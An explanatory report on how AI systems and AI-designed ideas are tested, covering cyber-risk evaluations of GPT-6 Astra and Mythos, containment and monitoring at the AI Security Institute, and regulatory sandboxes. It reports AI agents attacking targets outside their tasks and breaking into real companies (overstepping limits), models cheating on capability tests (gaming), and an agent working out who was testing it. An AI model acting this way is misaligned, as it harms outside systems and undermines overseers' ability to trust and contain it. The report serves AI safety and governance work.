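Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI, which had started a defensive programme called Daybreak in May, had one in about three months. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

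OpenAI began the rollout two days later with a limited set of organisations. It promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen that group through Daybreak.

A few days is long enough to notice that a new product keeps crashing, but not to repair an operating system. OpenAI relied on refusals to protect the public, as Anthropic did with Fable. Its decision would have been much riskier in April, before Glasswing partners had spent five months making repairs.

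The AI Security Institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported this on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began. OpenAI may have known sooner, but customers had to decide without that result whether to let Astra run on their computers.

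OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Who was left out, and who chose

Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies. The Next Web reports that the programme excluded most financial supervisors, who monitor whether banks are safe. Britain's banks received a briefing in May. In June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was still negotiating the terms of its access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*.

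Choosing partners by how many people rely on their software makes sense, because one repair by Apple or Microsoft reaches a huge number of users who never need the model themselves. This approach does less for a hospital that runs an old booking system from a small local supplier. Few people use any one such system, so none would rank high on Anthropic's list, but together they may hold millions of medical records. The Defense tier should help small suppliers if they hear about it and have someone with time to apply. Independent researchers can also join that tier, but they can't get Red Team access, no matter how good their past work is.

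Anthropic chose the first 11 partners itself, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have all invested in Anthropic or agreed to. These four would belong on almost any list of important software companies, so their inclusion doesn't show favouritism, but their investments make it harder for a rejected applicant to believe that the choice was fair. The Decoder points out that Anthropic has another conflict of interest because it sells protection against the threat it is publicising.

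In April, Anthropic suggested that it might eventually be best for an independent body to run this work, much as Toby Shevlane had proposed for structured access. By October, Anthropic was vetting applicants for the least restricted tier with the US government. A European electricity company that wants to test its own grid at that level of access therefore needs approval from an American company and the American government, neither of which is accountable to the people who would lose electricity if the grid failed.

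## What a controlled test needs

Trials of AI's work range from a computer checking a proof to patients taking a new drug. This table compares the main ones:

| Case | On trial | Setting | Who judged | Release gate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Ideas | Lean, for about 42% of the main results | A computer, OpenAI and outside mathematicians | None that covered every result | OpenAI withdrew three and revised fourteen |
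| AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula | Idea | Simulation using real records | Google | Good results on newer records | Google uses it across the company |
| The A-Lab's materials | Ideas | Robotic laboratory | The lab's software, then outside chemists | Target makes up over half the product | The team dropped its claim of novelty |
| The co-scientist's leukaemia drugs | Ideas | Cells in a dish | Google and its partners | Clinical trials, still to come | Three of five slowed leukaemia cells |
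| Rentosertib | Idea | Clinical trials | Trial doctors, then regulators | Approval by regulators | Encouraging, but from a very small trial |
| The AI Economist's taxes | Idea | Simulation, then an online game | The researchers | None | Mixed results with human players |
| Democratic AI's sharing rule | Idea | Online game | Players, by vote | None | Narrow win over the best traditional rule |
| Copilot in the business department | System | Officials' ordinary work | The department's evaluators | None | Time saved, but no robust evidence of higher productivity |
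| Doctronic's renewals | System and rule | Real patients in Utah | Doctronic's doctors and the state | Consistent safety, with no number | Still in the first stage after seven months |
| The AI Airlock | Ways to test medical AI | Workshops and simulations | The medicines regulator | None, because the usual approval still applies | Reports on testing methods |
| Claude Mythos Preview | System | About 200 selected organisations | Anthropic and the AI Security Institute | Anthropic's own decision | Public version with safeguards two months later |
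| GPT-6 Astra | System | Simulated networks, then selected users | OpenAI and the AI Security Institute | OpenAI's own safety rules | Rollout began before the institute published its findings |

In many of these cases, the organisation that made what was being tested also decided whether it had passed, and few such organisations had written down what would count as failure. Rentosertib's testing comes closest to being complete, largely because its maker has little choice under drug law.

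### The question and the pass mark

People running a trial need to choose the question, and a measure that can answer it, before they see any results. *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (Ranchordás, 2021) gives the example of a government that lets drivers go 20 km/h over the speed limit at weekends on certain motorways, then compares traffic flow and air quality there with those on roads where the old limit applies. The government would also need a pass mark, such as journeys at least 5% faster with no more than 1% extra pollution. Without one, if traffic sped up but pollution rose, both supporters and opponents could claim that the experiment had proved them right.

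The Copilot trials had measures but no pass mark, so no result could have counted as a failure. The A-Lab had a pass mark, but it couldn't show whether a material was new.

Safety tests of AI systems often rest on unstated assumptions. A tester thinks of a way the system could do harm, then designs a task to stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice network instead of a bank. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that testers should state the assumptions behind such tests. In this example, the tester would have to explain why a model that fails on the practice network would also fail against the bank. Others could then challenge that explanation, which is hard to do when a report contains only a score.

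Governments, too, can leave the pass mark unstated. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House later said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts such reviews as reasonable but wants published thresholds, fixed deadlines, clear outcomes and someone accountable for the decision. Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear what standards the Commerce Department would use in its own voluntary tests.

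Some secrecy is justified because developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. But officials can publish the threshold for passing without revealing the test. De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption long stated publicly how many bits a key could have before the rules applied, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly announce that a model fails if it completes more than one in ten simulated attacks, without ever revealing the simulations.

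### Something to compare it with

Even with a good measure, researchers can learn little without a comparison. The tax authority HMRC created one by giving out Copilot licences by lottery, and Insilico did so by giving some patients a placebo. The cross-government Copilot trial had no comparison. OpenAI and Ginkgo compared their protein recipe with a figure from another laboratory, which is better than no comparison but can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the equipment.

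Lawmakers often apply a new rule to everyone at once and compare the results with the past. In 2012, the Netherlands let dentists set their own prices under a temporary law that covered the whole country. If prices had risen by 10% that year, nobody could have said how much of the rise came from the law and how much from dentists' wages or rent. Ranchordás argues that a comparison group should live under the old rule while another group lives under the new one.

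She also wants governments to choose the groups at random where they can, which she calls difficult but not impossible. One obstacle is the principle that the law should treat people equally. French judges have accepted unequal treatment in an experiment since 1993, as long as the law defines the experiment's scope and how officials will evaluate it. A government that wanted to test an AI-designed benefit on half of the applicants would therefore have some precedent, at least in France.

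### How realistic the test has to be

AlphaEvolve's formula worked well in use partly because Google had tested it on records of real jobs. But the AI Economist's test with human players left out trade, the part that mattered most.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), an AI system that completes a task has shown that it can do at least that much, but a system that fails may succeed under other conditions. The AI Security Institute has found, for example, that giving AI agents more computing power changes how capable they appear. A model that fails a test with one hour of computing might pass with ten, and a well-funded attacker would pay for the extra time.

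A successful result can also mislead. In July 2026, the institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A model that copies an answer has not shown the skill the test was supposed to measure, so even the lower limit holds only if somebody checks how the model got its result.

Unlike a drug or a proof, an AI system may also notice that it is being tested. In April 2026, the institute described an agent inside one of its sandboxes that worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, even though the institute had taken measures to prevent this. This doesn't show that the agent behaved differently as a result, but an agent that knew this much could have.

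A realistic test costs money and adds risk, so it makes sense to ask whether a cheaper one would do. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) cites the OECD's view that a regulatory sandbox works best when the rules are unclear, the product is promising, and live testing would reveal things that a consultation or an ordinary pilot couldn't. Doctronic's question fits that description, since a consultation can't reveal how often patients forget to mention ibuprofen. A company that only wants to know whether a rule applies to its product can ask the regulator instead.

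### Containment

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several organisations acted on outside systems without permission. One of these organisations, the AI Security Institute, paused its riskiest cyber tests and published an account in August.

The AI Security Institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, which made the tests more realistic but harder to contain. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre: it now controls internet access more tightly, it monitors tests while they run, and it has reconsidered how it designs the tests and their environments.

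By 1 October, the institute was able to resume most of its testing. It says the changes are only the first phase of the work. Live monitoring seems the most useful of the three for an agent that needs the internet to do its task, because nobody writing a list of permitted websites can anticipate everything the agent might do on them. But a person or program has to recognise trouble and stop the agent before it does much damage.

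In October, hundreds of scientists published an open letter asking organisations to keep AI models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports 499 signatures, including those of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The scientists also want an international body to set containment standards and publish a record of failures.

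Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the letter. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that he thinks the incidents point mainly to engineering mistakes, not to a threat to humanity's existence. He may be right, but that is hardly an argument against disconnecting the models, because an engineer can't accidentally leave a connection open in a building that has none. The letter itself treats the incidents partly as failures of basic security.

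OpenAI has done part of what the letter asks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. The company also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. It no longer relies on sandboxing alone, and monitors its frontier models in most of the places where people use them. A model gets more access in stages as it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees and then by customers, with a safety review before each step.

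In biology, researchers can likewise limit what an AI is able to design. The team behind the AI-designed phages left viruses that infect people out of the training data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that this kind of filtering works well for protein models that anyone can download, but that further training may undo its effect. Someone who downloads such a model could remove part of the protection by training it on the missing data.

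### Independent judges with the power to stop

Doctronic pays the doctors who review its AI, and Google used its own model to evaluate the co-scientist's hypotheses. Chemists with no stake in the A-Lab found its mistakes by examining the X-ray patterns, but they did so only after publication, and the correction took more than two years.

The AI Security Institute is a more useful outside judge because it can test models before release. According to the think tank CEPA, it was the only judge outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, and it published its evaluation within a week. But developers give it access voluntarily, and the risk of losing that access gives it a reason to soften its criticism, even if it never does. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to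 withhold new models from the British testers until the US had reviewed them. In September, the institute wrote that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. A minister has since said that the institute is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Judges also need enough skilled staff. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) names regulators' capacity as one of three main difficulties for EU countries, along with coordinating authorities and attracting companies. Those other two can strain regulators' capacity. For example, a sandbox that attracts many companies needs more people to supervise them.

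Finding a danger doesn't help much if nobody can act on it. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out that the institute doesn't approve or ban models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that governments have mostly not set up review systems for AI like the ones they have for drugs and cars. The developer therefore usually decides whether to release a model. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer that withholds a model loses the sales it would have made.

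Officials can also stop a trial too early. The Dutch experiment with dentists' prices ended under political pressure before anyone could tell whether it would work, and politicians disregarded the regulator's preliminary evaluation. Stopping rules should therefore protect the trial as well as the public. Utah's rules, for example, could pause the pilot automatically after one death or two serious injuries linked to a renewal, and otherwise require it to run for its full term.

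### What 250 clean cases can show

A trial in which nobody is harmed is stronger evidence of safety if the trial is larger. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If there was no harm in n cases, the true rate of harm may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The rule takes only a few lines to derive. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

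(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero.

| Clean cases | Highest plausible rate of harm | Harms in 100,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

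The first stage of Doctronic's pilot covers 250 patients. Doctors approve every renewal at this stage, so the state should count the dangerous renewals the AI recommended rather than injuries. If the doctors found none in 250, up to 1.2% of the AI's recommendations could still be dangerous.

Even that assumes the doctors notice every dangerous recommendation. If they notice only 80%, the 250 cases provide only as much evidence as 200 would, and the limit rises to 1.5%.

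The second stage covers 1,000 patients, but the strength of its evidence depends on how many decisions doctors review. If they review every decision, as the agreement requires, and find nothing dangerous, the limit falls to 0.3%. If they review only a 10% sample, as Fierce Healthcare reported, finding nothing dangerous in those 100 cases would give a limit of 3%, which is weaker evidence than the first stage provides.

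In the third stage, evidence would build up again. Suppose the AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 5% of them. After six months with no errors found, they would have checked 3,000 renewals, and the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.1%. But patients would also have received 57,000 renewals that no doctor had checked. It would be safer to do more of the checking before that stage, when fewer patients would be exposed to any errors.

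The rule of three also gives a rough idea of how many tests an AI agent needs. InfoCom reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, or about one in 47,000. Someone who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 98% chance of finding none. This calculation treats the runs as independent, but they weren't, because all three cases stemmed from the same error in the test set-up. A hundred thousand clean runs without such an error may show very little about what happens when one occurs.

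### Harm, records and what happens after release

Since a clean trial can't rule out harm, someone has to be responsible when harm occurs. The EU's AI Act holds the company liable, while Utah's agreement leaves it uncertain what a harmed patient would have to prove. Insurers can use the rule of three as a starting point for setting a price. After a clean trial of any size, they should allow for an average of up to about three harms in the next group of the same size (n × 3/n).

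People outside a trial need protection too, and they can't claim compensation for harm they don't know about. InfoCom reports that two of the companies in Anthropic's three cases learned of the break-in from Anthropic. A developer that finds such a case should be required to tell those affected.

Publishing failures also helps people who weren't harmed, such as scientists deciding how far to trust the co-scientist. The AI Security Institute set a good example when it disclosed its own incident and, in October, published a study of why the model behaved as it did.

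Even honest results are of little use if nobody can compare them. Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, observe that early trials of AI in companies are often informal and differ from team to team, so later teams can't build on the evidence. They built a shared sandbox in Finland that records who approved each experiment and what users did, and treats these records as part of the results. If one council found that a redaction tool missed one name in 50, another could look up which documents the first council had used and decide whether its own were similar.

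Testing also has to continue after release. Years after cerivastatin was approved, reports from doctors revealed that it was dangerous. Google kept measuring AlphaEvolve's formula once it was in use. Most of the government Copilot trials ended with a report, although the product continues to change.

### Whether sandboxes deserve to be called experiments

Legal scholars have long criticised government experiments. Ranchordás argues that regulatory sandboxes and temporary laws tend to have weak methods and that politics often shapes them. She relies partly on a 2019 study by France's Council of State, which advises the government and judges disputes with it. The Council reviewed two decades of legal experiments and found contradictory aims, badly chosen samples and measures that the authorities extended to everyone before evaluating them. Some experiments existed only to support a decision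 that officials had already made.

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator usually picks a few firms case by case, so the results may not apply to others. Critics whom Ranchordás cites also fear a race to the bottom, in which a country admits weak firms on easy terms to attract start-ups and its neighbours feel they have to do the same. The French financial regulator has complained that a firm outside the sandbox must obey every rule while a competitor inside it with a similar product gets lighter treatment.

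Ranchordás seems right to connect these complaints by arguing that a badly designed experiment can be a legal problem as well as a scientific one. Governments may treat people differently in an experiment because everyone stands to gain from what is learned. If the design is too poor for anyone to learn from it, that justification disappears and the experiment simply favours some firms.

Her example is a Dutch scheme that gave doctoral students scholarships instead of employment contracts. Only one university, Groningen, where she was teaching, signed up. Students there complained of unequal treatment, and without a proper comparison, nobody could tell whether the scholarships had caused any of the results.

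*Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that sandboxes produce data that regulators can use, let the public take part in debates about rules, and encourage established firms to think differently. This is its reply to experts who dismiss sandboxes as a way for a country to signal that it welcomes technology. The argument about data is the strongest, but only if someone collects the right data. The Financial Conduct Authority's launch figures, for example, were the wrong data for judging whether customers were better off.

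Another reply is that critics expect too much. Ranchordás herself says that legal experiments aren't meant to be equivalent to clinical trials, and that a sandbox differs from an experimental law, which changes the rules for a representative part of the population. Oeko-Institut's *Regulatory Experiments Guide for Public Administrations* similarly distinguishes a sandbox, which tests an innovation by exempting it from certain rules, from a "regulatory innovation trial", which tests a new rule before the government makes it permanent. The guide adds that real schemes often mix the two.

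This reply works for some sandboxes. The AI Airlock aimed to learn how to test medical AI, and a regulator can learn a lot about that from a handful of carefully studied products, without a control group. The reply works much less well for Utah, which wants to know whether an AI can safely renew prescriptions without a doctor. That question is about a rule for the whole state, and five months of agreement between the AI and the company's own doctors can't answer it.

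A regulator could admit almost any firm to a small, well-contained trial if it had stated in advance what the firm must achieve before serving more customers. OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* stresses the need for thorough criteria both for entry and for assessing trials. A regulator with time to write only one set properly should choose the assessment criteria, because a weak firm that fails a good test does little harm.

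### Different ideas need different tests

A mathematical proof needs almost no containment, so the effort can go into checking that the formal statement means what people think it means. A software flaw needs a lot of containment, because the people who could repair it need to hear about it before anyone else.

Drugs fall in between, and staged trials suit them well. An AI system needs stages too, but testers have to watch it more closely than a drug, since it can respond to the test and its developer can change it quickly.

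Policies are the hardest to test because some of their effects appear only when everyone lives under them. However good the pilot is, part of the test has to happen after the policy becomes law.

A legislature can prepare for this with a sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. If the clause also states what the law must achieve by then, the first few years serve as a final trial. People may act differently under a law that might not last, so legislators would probably learn more from a ten-year sunset than from a two-year one. The expiry should also be automatic. Ranchordás reports that some experimental rules in the Netherlands became permanent despite clearly negative results.
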